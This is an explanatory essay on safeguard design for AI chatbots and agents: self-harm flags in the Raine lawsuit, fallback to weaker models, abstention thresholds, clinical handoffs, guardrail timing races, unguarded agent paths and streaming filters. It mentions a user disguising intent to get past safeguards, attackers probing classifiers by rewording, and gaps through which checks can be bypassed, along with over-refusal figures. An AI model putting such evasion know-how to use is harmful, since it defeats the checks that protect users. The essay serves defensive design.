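Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. Their complaint is partly about what a company should do with its own risk signals. As quoted by Tech Policy Press, it alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's ChatGPT conversations in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Fortune (2025) also reported the 377 figure.

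The family argues that OpenAI could have acted on these signals. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that the company was able to stop dangerous conversations, direct users to help and send messages to human reviewers. They also allege that OpenAI was already using such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. These are the family's allegations, not court findings.

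In October 2025, the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam's death, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT originally had instructions to refuse when users asked about self-harm. The lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation and give users space to feel heard, while not encouraging or enabling self-harm. They also allege that in February 2025 the company removed self-harm from its category of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

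If this account is correct, the system detected the risk, and the company's written instructions were to continue. The flags were not lost through a technical fault, and better detection would not have changed how they were handled.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025 and denied responsibility. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also cited his statements that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argues that he broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past its safeguards.

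According to PC Gamer, OpenAI also objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and criticised it for blaming Adam.

The two sides disagree about the cause of Adam's death, but both describe a system that responded to signs of risk many times. If ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times, the warning signs had some effect on its answers, whether through OpenAI's classifiers or the model's own judgement. The family argues that the response should have gone further. The published numbers cannot settle this because they do not show which of the 377 flagged messages led to a referral, or what else ChatGPT wrote in those replies.

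The number of messages that prompt action depends heavily on the confidence threshold. If OpenAI had acted only on flags with scores above 90%, it would have passed over 354 of the 377 messages but still had 23 occasions to intervene, assuming the scores were available at the time, as the family claims.

### The flags that worked

Cases like these can show that a warning existed and that the conversation continued anyway. If the records become public, they can also show the order of events, such as whether a flag came before or after a harmful answer. The cases cannot show how often enforcement fails, because outsiders learn about them mainly through lawsuits and news stories, which rarely cover the times a flag ended a dangerous conversation and the person got help.

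The number of users who drew similar flags but came to no harm is also missing, and only OpenAI has the data to work it out. Twenty-three flags at more than 90% confidence may be extremely rare among ChatGPT's users, or fairly common among people who write to it about depression. A company could have a person read every such conversation if they are rare, but it would need many more reviewers or another signal to identify the most urgent cases if they are common.

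Individual cases also don't show what would have happened if the company had enforced the flag. A user might have stopped, reworded the message or gone to another service. SAFESHIELD's experiment compares enforcing a flag with not enforcing it, but its prompts came from a public collection and no real user was at risk.

A company could help answer this question by replaying flagged requests from its records with enforcement switched off and examining the responses without sending them to anyone. This would measure how many harmful responses the rest of the pipeline lets through when a flag has no effect. It would not measure how users would have reacted to being stopped, which matters most in cases like Adam Raine's.

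### How long a flag should last

In both GAO's tests and the Raine case, the risk built up over many messages. SAFESHIELD could not have accounted for this, because it processes each request independently. A user can also reword a rejected request and have it assessed again. Under the one-way rule, by contrast, a single false alarm can restrict an entire conversation.

A company could choose something in between, such as restricting a conversation only after several flags. Suppose a check catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent. One user makes up to ten attempts to get a harmful answer, while another sends 20 harmless messages.

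| Rule | Chance that the first user gets a harmful answer | Chance that the second user's conversation becomes restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each message alone | 65% | 0% |
| Restrict after the first flag | 10% | 18% |
| Restrict after the third flag | 27% | 0.1% |

A system that waits for the third flag before restricting a user prevents most of the harmful answers the first user would otherwise get, and almost never restricts the second. If the system keeps no memory between messages, the second user still has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, but can continue afterward.

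In practice, errors are not independent. A nurse who spends an afternoon asking about overdoses may set off the same false alarm repeatedly and quickly reach the third flag. The first user's attempts are not independent either, since each refusal reveals something about what the check detects. That user can also reset the count by opening a new conversation, unless the company attaches flags to the account. Account flags are harder to evade, but a false alarm then counts against the user in unrelated conversations too.

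Counting flags has another weakness, which is that it ignores signals too weak to count as flags. A company could instead keep a running total that fades over time:

new total = d × old total + new signal.

Here d is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the total decays. Suppose d is 0.9, each message produces a weak signal of 0.3, and the system acts when the total passes 0.9. It would act on the fourth message, when the total reaches 1.03. If the signals then stopped, the total would fall below 0.5 after seven more messages. Under the one-way rule, which keeps only the highest signal, the level would stay at 0.3 however long the conversation went on.

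The Raine family's allegations describe a pattern that a system could detect only by tracking messages over time. Edelson PC claims that Adam's use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. A running total would reveal this trend, but it would also rise for a novelist writing a book about suicide.

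How long a flag should last also depends on what raised it. If a customer tells the pharmacy's chatbot that they want to die, that statement is still relevant ten messages later when they ask about paracetamol, even if they have talked about hay fever in between. A flag raised by a passage in the leaflet is not evidence about the customer, so there is little reason to carry it forward.

The system can also remember a flag without continuing the restriction. The checks on the next message would use the earlier flag as information without being bound by it, much as SAFESHIELD's release check uses the retrieved passages without having to accept any earlier decision. This would help the nurse, whose later messages might explain the questions. It would also give an attacker a chance to explain away the first flag. A company might therefore use this approach only for subjects like medicine, where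 false refusals do real harm, and keep the restriction in place after a request for help with a weapon.

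## What should happen to a flagged request

A binding flag takes the decision away from the generating model, but the company still has to choose what the user gets instead. The system can refuse, fall back to a less capable model, or hand the case to a person. If the worry is that the answer may be wrong, it can also abstain. A false alarm does less harm when the outcome is milder, so the company can tolerate more of them.

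In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, a classifier raised about 11.1 false alarms for every correct flag. Suppose a false refusal does 1 unit of harm, giving a harmless user a weaker answer does 0.2 units, and fully answering a harmful request does R units. Suppose also that the weaker model gives an attacker a tenth as much help. The table shows the total harm from one correct flag and the 11.1 false alarms that come with it.

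| What the system does | Cost | R = 2 | R = 20 | R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the flag | R | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Falls back | 0.1R + 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Refuses | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Falling back to a weaker model is the best response to a flag when a missed harm is between about 2.5 and 89 times as bad as a false refusal. Above 89, refusal is better because the harm that still gets through the weaker model outweighs the false refusals avoided. If refusal were the only alternative to ignoring the flag, it would be the better choice only when a missed harm was more than 11.1 times as bad as a false refusal.

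The 0.2 and the tenth are invented figures. In practice they are linked, because a model that serves harmless users almost as well may do the same for attackers.

### Fallback in Claude Fable

Anthropic has used fallback on its Claude Fable models since launching the first one in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers currently check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web results, connected services and memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback.

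What happens next depends on the subject:

| Flagged request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology or chemistry with both medical and weapons uses, such as virology | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no fallback |

Reasoning extraction is different because a weaker model can't safely take over the request. Anthropic treats these attempts as *distillation*, which means using one model's output to train another. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus models also block these requests outright. Sending such a request to Opus would presumably either fail again or expose Opus's reasoning instead.

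In the other cases, the user gets a notice that the model has changed, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged text remains in the conversation after the switch, so Fable's classifiers may trigger another fallback. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before switching back.

Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry, or send it to a less capable model. Retrying helps people with harmless requests, but it also lets attackers test one wording after another. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier model development, where Anthropic's false alarm rates were lowest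 as of September 2026. Requests blocked at that stage for cybersecurity are free. The charge probably deters someone who sends thousands of variations more than someone who sends ten, and users also pay it when their harmless requests are blocked by mistake.

Developers who call Claude from their own programs through the API must configure fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason with status code 200, which normally signals success. A program that checks only for error codes could therefore treat a refusal as a completed answer.

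The second model has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Anthropic also uses fallback between Opus models. Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on biology requests with potential weapons uses, and both fall back to Opus 4.8 on some offensive cybersecurity requests. A question can be too dangerous for one model to answer but acceptable for a less capable one. Opus 5 does not fall back on biology, for example, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create significant risk.

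### What harmless users lose

Fallback is mild enough that Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a safety margin covering almost all biology questions. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifier. Biology requests are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about such work could look like a request about a poison.

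To narrow the margin, Anthropic consulted experts in August 2026 and rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the mix of requests stayed the same, about that share of the earlier fallbacks involved questions that Anthropic now lets Fable answer, such as what a lab result means. Refusing those requests outright would have been much harder to justify than using a fallback.

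The 85% measures only the reduction in fallbacks. Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research with potential weapons uses, but it did not give a detection rate. Researchers also still face much of the disruption, since requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continue to fall back. Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

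*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives some evidence of how much worse the fallback answers were at launch. Vals AI, which tests models independently, scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's safeguards had refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as wrong.

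Opus therefore recovered 37.6 percentage points. A perfect score from Fable would have been 6.8 points above the combined result, so on these questions fallback lost at most about 15% as many points as refusal would have.

The gap may be larger on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on extended work, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a switch and 17.6% of those where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole difference. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% on its own.

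These evaluators could not readily tell which model they had tested. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer text, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and published a blended score, which measures the service a customer receives rather than Fable alone.

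The GPQA result also shows a limit of fallback. If Opus 4.8 can answer graduate-level science questions almost as well as Fable, falling back to it does little to keep those answers from someone with bad intentions. Anthropic's argument depends on harder tasks, since it found that Fable 5 can outperform experts at some complex biology and give operational support with other work. Fallback suits harms that require such abilities. It would not help with the pharmacy's paracetamol question, because a much weaker model can also provide the number of tablets that is dangerous.

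### Routing and extra checks at OpenAI

OpenAI has switched models for a different reason in conversations about emotional distress, where the danger is a careless answer and a less capable model would be the wrong replacement. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) was sending the sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, for a quicker response, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model.

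Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system switched models only temporarily and for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, paying customers complained that they could not turn the switching off and could not easily tell when it happened. Anthropic's notice, label and off switch avoid both problems.

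OpenAI's more recent descriptions focus on changing the answer. In May 2026, OpenAI described updates that help ChatGPT recognise risk as it develops and use that context to calm a situation, refuse harmful details or suggest something safer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message typically reveals the user's intent. This approach is closer to an advisory flag than to a fallback. For the paracetamol question, the reply could give the safe dose but leave out what an overdose would take.

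OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an automated second check that can delay the response to a suspicious request. If the system finds the response safe to provide, the response continues. Otherwise, the user may not receive it. When the second check clears a false alarm, the user waits longer but does not get a weaker answer.

In June 2026, OpenAI also let some users retry the request while they waited, using GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that did not use the extra check. OpenAI promised that this control would not silently switch models. A later version of the help page does not mention the retry option.

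A flag at OpenAI can also affect later requests. Under the June rules, if a user made many potentially risky biology or cybersecurity requests, OpenAI could temporarily check everything they sent to the more capable GPT-5.6 models, including unrelated questions. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it assesses as higher risk. That boundary rules out most of the ambiguous cybersecurity requests that Astra would normally answer.

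OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily suspend an API developer's access to the models it considers most capable in cybersecurity. The suspension can be limited to one end user if the developer has given each user a separate identifier. Without identifiers, it can cover the whole organisation, so one customer's behaviour could interrupt the service for everyone else.

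The system still refuses some requests outright. According to OpenAI's figures, Astra gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of severe biology requests, down from 5.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it unnecessarily refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%. Because harmless questions are far more common, the increase in unnecessary refusals could affect more people, though the drop in unsafe responses probably matters more for safety.

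Both companies also let the outcome depend on who is asking. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI reviews applications from people and organisations that do defensive cybersecurity work, and approved users get fewer refusals on supported models. The setting is off by default, and some of the newest models require a higher level of approval. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programmes use evidence that a classifier cannot get from the request, since a penetration tester with a client's permission may write the same sentence as a criminal. An attacker can still take over an approved account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its own threat model.

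### When to abstain

A system that may abstain needs a minimum probability of being right, below which it doesn't answer. *Chow's rule*, from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters, gives this threshold.

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. A correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and abstaining costs d. The expected cost of answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer only if 1 − p is less than d, which means

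p > 1 − d.

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, d is 0.2 and the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 70 questions, a 70% chance on each of 20 and a 30% chance on each of the other 10.

| Policy | Expected errors | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 16.5 | 0 | 16.5 |
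| Answer only above 80% | 3.5 | 30 | 9.5 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Following the rule nearly halves the total loss compared with answering every question. If the loss from abstaining, d, were 0.4 instead, the threshold would fall to 60%, and the chatbot should also answer the 20 questions in the middle group. For a pharmacy, d can be high because some parents would guess the dose if they got no answer. The loss from an error can also be very high there, and the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two losses.

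A language model does not come with a reliable value of p, so a company has to estimate it, and a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

### An instruction and a gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested two ways to make a model abstain and then combined them. The first was an instruction in the prompt to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The second was a gate outside the model, which calculated how poorly supported an answer was:

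S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3.

A measures how much three answers to the same question agree. P measures how similar the answers remain after the system rephrases the question. C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied documents. The gate withheld the answer if S was above 0.55. In the combined version, either the instruction or the gate could stop an answer, which is the "believe the positive" rule again.

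Hintsanen wrote 50 test questions. Ten had an answer in the supplied text, ten had no answer, and ten came with two sources that contradicted each other. Another ten came with text on the right topic that did not contain the answer. The last ten were unanswerable but included pressure to answer confidently. The table shows the share of all 50 questions on which each model either answered when it should have declined or answered incorrectly.

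| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate mostly failed on contradictory sources, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o still answered 7 of the 10 questions. The model tended to repeat one source's answer every time, so the answer was consistent and its words appeared in the documents. In these cases A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. An answer with all three minimum values has an S of about 0.54, just low enough to pass. If a pharmacy's leaflet and website gave different maximum doses, the gate could release either figure.

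The instruction handled the contradictions but made the models too cautious elsewhere. With it, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each declined one of the ten questions they could have answered, while the gate declined none. The combined version had the same problem as the instruction because either part could stop an answer.

Hintsanen concludes that neither mechanism was sufficient alone. The main test only weakly supports this. On GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the combined version and the instruction alone both handled 98% of questions correctly. On GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate prevented one more bad answer out of 50.

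A second test supports the gate more strongly. Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no supporting documents and counted any answer as a failure. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 with the instruction, but on all 100 with the gate. A company whose model follows instructions unreliably would benefit from the gate.

However, the scoring favoured the gate, because it counted some of the models' answers as failures even though they may have been true. C is always zero when there are no documents, so the gate is biased towards withholding even facts that the model would reliably get right. That may be right for a chatbot that should answer only from approved leaflets, but it would make a general assistant much less useful.

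Another obstacle is the number of model calls the combined version needs, which Hintsanen estimates at about 22 per question. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow the instruction more reliably or detect contradictions without help. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for conflict between the sources, which would directly address the gate's main failure.

### Handoff in a clinical checker

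Abstaining leaves the user without an answer, whereas a handoff is supposed to get them one from a person. Wu and colleagues, whose rule-based checks appeared in the discussion of models under pressure, measured how much a medical system depends on handoffs.

Each language model had to attach a structured form to its answer, stating what kind of advice it was giving, how confident it was and what information was missing. Five gates then applied fixed rules to the form and the answer:

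| Gate | Example of what it checks |
|---|---|
| Format | The form is complete and readable |
| Authority | An answer to a patient does not diagnose or prescribe |
| Completeness | The model does not recommend treatment while important facts are missing |
| Tools | Any record the model opened belongs to the right patient |
| Consistency | Removing information does not make the advice more specific |

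If an answer broke a rule, the system usually identified the rule and returned the answer to the model for correction, up to twice. If that failed, it escalated the case. A patient mismatch led to an immediate block, because acting on the wrong person's record may be irreversible.

Wu and colleagues scored each set-up with handoff on and off. When it was on, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every blocked or escalated answer. When it was off, the user received the original answer. The table shows results on 200 synthetic medical scenarios for the version they recommend, in which extra prompts help the model correct its form.

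| Model | Violations without checks | Violations with handoff | Violations without handoff | Answers delivered with handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

Wu and colleagues report that, with handoff, the rate of violations reaching users was at most 6% for all five models, and the highest rate in their detailed results is 4.0%. Without handoff, they give a range of 0% to 50%, which leaves out the weaker set-ups. Qwen's rate without handoff reached 82% when the system only blocked answers and did not try to correct them.

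The violation rates with handoff are low partly because an answer that nobody receives cannot count as a violation. The last column is more informative. With handoff on, Qwen looked almost as safe as Sonnet only because the system withheld nearly half of Qwen's answers.

Much of the difference came from how often each model could correct itself. Sonnet fixed its answer in 82% to 96% of attempts, while Qwen succeeded in fewer than 10%. Qwen's most common violation on the synthetic scenarios was a malformed form, and the system could not guide a correction without a readable one. Some of the withheld answers may therefore have contained reasonable medical advice that was formatted incorrectly.

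Wu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B without added pressure on their 2,935 scenarios, which come from patient records at three hospital sites. When the system attempted corrections, violations reached users in 0.0% of cases with handoff and 2.4% without it. The system delivered 98.0% of the answers. This model could have run without handoff at a fairly low violation rate, at least by the rules that the gates enforce.

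Those rules did not cover everything a doctor would worry about. The physician reviewed 30 delivered answers and found five potentially harmful, two of them at catastrophic severity. The errors included misread lab results, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug.

The same physician also reviewed 20 intercepted outputs without knowing that the system had intercepted them. The physician rated none as harmful but marked all 20 as lacking critical information, which is unsurprising because each output was the fixed message that had replaced the original answer. The review therefore cannot show how many of the original answers were dangerous or how many the system withheld needlessly. No clinician took over these cases. In the test, the system only declined to answer and advised seeing someone else, so patients would have received the missing information only if a person had then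 provided it.

### How much work a handoff creates

Wu and colleagues suggest that passing 20% to 30% of a system's answers to people is tolerable if enough clinical staff are available. The number of staff needed depends on how many questions the service receives. If a hospital's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and each handoff takes a clinician five minutes, handoffs at those rates would take about 167 to 250 hours of clinicians' time a day.

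| Set-up | Cases handed over per day | Clinician hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, with corrections | 200 | 17 |
| Llama 70B, with corrections and extra prompts | 400 | 33 |
| Llama 70B, blocking only | 870 | 73 |
| 20% to 30% handed over | 2,000 to 3,000 | 167 to 250 |
| Llama 8B, with about 36% of answers delivered | 6,400 | 533 |

The hospital would need about 67 clinicians on eight-hour shifts with the 8-billion-parameter model, but about two with the larger model and corrections. Although both setups have the same 0.0% violation rate with handoff, the savings in staff time could easily cover the cost of a better model.

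The extra prompts that Wu and colleagues recommend also don't suit every model. They raised Qwen's share of delivered answers from 21.5% to 51.5%, but lowered Llama 70B's from 98.0% to 96.0%, which would double its handoffs. A company would have to test them on its own model.

Training the model to fill in its forms correctly can also help. Training Llama 8B on medical scenarios raised its violation rates without the gates by 13 to 38 percentage points across three tests, mainly because the model produced more malformed forms. Adding 400 training examples of correct forms brought the rates below their original levels.

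Judging by the physician's ratings, staff could be busy with the wrong cases. If one in six delivered answers were potentially harmful, about 1,600 such answers would reach users every day, while the system handed over only 200 cases. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one physician's ratings of 30 answers, and the plausible range is about 700 to 3,300. Still, clinicians might do more good if they also read a sample of the answers that passed, instead of reviewing only what the rules withheld.

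The d in Chow's rule also has to include this work. If a company counts only the user's inconvenience, a smooth handoff makes d very small. When d is 0.04, the threshold rises to 96%, and all 100 questions from the earlier example go to a person. Including the clinician's time raises d, so the easier questions stay with the chatbot.

### Choosing the right person

A handoff also requires someone who can judge the particular risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for model actions the user may not have authorised. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. Through the API, the task stops. The user is the right reviewer here because they know what they asked for. Letting the user approve a request flagged as possible misuse would defeat the purpose of the flag, since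 the user is the person under suspicion.

OpenAI similarly advises developers whose agents do sensitive cybersecurity work to review each proposed action against the approved scope, deny those outside it, and pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person to approve. The human reviewer then sees only part of the work and can compare a specific action with a written scope, which is easier than judging a whole conversation.

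The pharmacy already employs pharmacists who can handle the paracetamol question. They can ask who the tablets are for and how many the person has already taken, then answer the parent or get urgent help for someone in danger. If the pharmacy receives only a few such questions a day, it can send them all to a pharmacist at the counter.

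## When a safeguard is slow, incomplete or down

Refusal, fallback and handoff all depend on a check returning its result before the system acts. A check may finish too late, never receive the text it should assess, or fail to run. Designers have to decide in advance how the system should treat a missing result.

Saltzer and Schroeder answered this question for stored data with a principle they called *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to allow it. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints their argument for a security course. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out legitimate users, and someone soon notices, whereas a bug in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let in people it should have refused, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

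Most AI safeguards block a request only if a classifier flags it. If the classifier returns no verdict, the request passes just as if it had been judged harmless, unless engineers make the surrounding code wait for an explicit "safe" verdict.

Sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails*, from the JavaScript documentation for its Agents SDK (a software kit for building agents), contains both kinds of bug. One check should stop a customer-support agent from doing maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it blocks everything except homework. A developer who copied it would notice when it blocked the first real customer's request. Another check looks for maths in the agent's answer and treats a missing verdict as "no maths", a bug that a developer could miss for months. OpenAI's separate guide, *Guardrails and human review*, has the homework condition the right way round, but its code also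 lets a request through if the verdict is missing.

### A guardrail that runs alongside the agent

In the Agents SDK, an *input guardrail* checks the user's message and stops the run if it detects a problem. By default, it starts at the same time as the agent. Suppose an agent manages files and its guardrail is meant to block requests to delete them. With invented timings, a run could go like this:

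| Time | Guardrail | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts checking the request | Starts working on the request |
| 600 ms | Still checking | Calls the tool that deletes the file |
| 700 ms | Still checking | The tool finishes, and the file is gone |
| 900 ms | Flags the request | The SDK stops the run |

The flag was correct and the agent could not overrule it, but the flag came 200 milliseconds too late. A small guardrail model will often finish before a large agent model has chosen a tool, so a developer's tests may never reveal the problem. It is more likely to appear when the guardrail is slow, for example under heavy traffic.

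A developer, rach (2025), noticed this soon after the kit's release and proposed making the agent wait, citing file deletion as an example, in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*. An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposal in April 2025, replying that the behaviour was intended and that developers who wanted the check first could run it themselves before starting the agent. When asked for the reason, the maintainer answered "for latency". A later bug report, on version 0.1.0, described tools still running after the guardrail had stopped the agent.

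In November 2025, another contributor, RVV-karma, documented a new setting, planned for version 0.5, that makes the agent wait. Developers have to turn it on. Parallel running was still the default in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the documentation.

Running the guardrail and the agent in parallel, the default, saves time. If the guardrail takes g milliseconds and the agent's first step takes m, running them in sequence takes g + m, while running them in parallel takes whichever is longer. Every user gets a faster response, and only flagged requests waste the agent's work. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, one classifier flagged 1,089, so parallel running would waste about 1% of the model's answers. For a chatbot with no tools, the time saved is worth that waste, as long as the application withholds each answer until the guardrail finishes its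 check.

An agent with tools can do harm before the guardrail finishes. OpenAI recommends the blocking mode when starting the main agent is too costly or risky. A developer could also start the agent and the guardrail together but hold the first tool call until the guardrail finishes. The table compares the options using the same timings.

| Arrangement | Earliest tool call | If the guardrail flags the request |
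|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 600 ms | The tool may already have run |
| Parallel, with tool calls held | 900 ms | No tool runs, but some computation is wasted |
| Blocking | 1,500 ms | Neither the model nor the tool runs |

Holding the call keeps most of the speed gain and would have saved the file. It doesn't help if the generating model must never receive the text, for instance because the system has to mask private details in it first.

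The *Quickstart* for OpenAI Guardrails, a separate library, advises developers to add a user's message to the conversation history only after the checks pass. Otherwise the application sends a blocked message to the model again with every later turn.

### Paths that no guardrail covers

A pharmacy might divide its work between three agents. A reception agent takes the customer's message, a prescriptions agent looks up records and places orders, and a delivery agent books the courier and writes the reply. The developer could give each agent an input guardrail and an output guardrail.

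Only two of those six guardrails would run. According to the Python edition of OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail runs only if its agent is first in the chain, and an output guardrail only if its agent produces the final output. Anything the reception agent passes on, such as a misleading summary of the request, would reach the prescriptions agent unchecked. If the prescriptions agent answered the customer and had no output guardrail, nothing would check the reply, even if the other two agents had output guardrails.

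Developers can fill part of this gap with *tool guardrails*, which are attached to a tool instead of an agent and run every time an agent calls that tool. They check the call before it runs and the result afterwards. They can allow the call, stop the whole run, or skip the call and return a message so that the agent can continue. But they work only on tools that the developer has written as ordinary functions.

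| Path | Guardrail available in the kit |
|---|---|
| Customer's message to the first agent | Input guardrail |
| Handoff from one agent to another | None on the handoff itself |
| Call to a function the developer wrote | Tool guardrail |
| OpenAI's hosted tools, such as web search and code interpreter | No tool guardrail |
| Shell commands, file patches and computer control | No tool guardrail |
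| One agent calling another as a tool | No direct option for a tool guardrail |
| Final answer | Output guardrail of the last agent |

Some of the most powerful tools have no guardrails of their own. A shell command, for example, can delete any file the agent has permission to delete. An output guardrail can receive a list of what the agent produced during the turn as well as the final answer, but by then the command has run.

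Human approval covers some of what tool guardrails miss. OpenAI's guide recommends pausing for a person's decision before shell commands, edits and cancellations. The pause also works after a handoff or inside a nested agent. The guide warns that applications built with the kit do not inherit the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex. A company that has used Codex could easily assume that they do.

Microsoft's Foundry also lets a company assign an agent a guardrail that includes spotlighting or a test of whether the supplied documents support an answer, but neither check runs because Foundry does not yet support them for agents. The guardrails apply only to agents built in Foundry's own agent service, not to others the company has registered in Foundry.

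These gaps are all failures of complete mediation. A company can look for them before an attack by choosing a harmless phrase that every check should flag, sending it along each path, and seeing which checks respond.

### Text that appears before the flag

When an answer is streamed, the user may also read text before the filter has checked it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for the OpenAI models on Azure. In the default mode, the service collects a chunk of the answer, filters it, and sends it only if it passes, so the user gets the text in bursts. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends each token immediately and filters the text afterwards. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops, but Microsoft promises only to flag the violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending content.

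A thousand characters is about 170 words, more than enough to state how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for song lyrics, and the flag covers 991 characters.

The application can then remove the text from the screen. If the model writes 200 characters a second, 1,000 characters take five seconds, during which someone reading at 240 words a minute would read only about 20 words. Quick removal therefore does a lot to protect a user who comes across harmful text by accident, but little to stop someone who wants the text and can record it as it arrives. It also works only if the developer has written the code to remove the text.

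Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Customers who choose the asynchronous mode may lose Microsoft's copyright protection for material that the filter flags late. Amazon's Bedrock offers a similar choice and also buffers text by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Customers have to opt in to the riskier mode on both services, but it is the default in OpenAI's kit.

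Developers can also combine the modes. In the asynchronous mode, the service regularly reports how much of the text it has checked. An application could show text immediately but wait until the service has checked it before saving it, emailing it or passing it to another program.

### When the check cannot run

When a safeguard cannot run, the system can *fail closed*, stopping the request, or *fail open*, letting it through unchecked. The principle of fail-safe defaults calls for failing closed.

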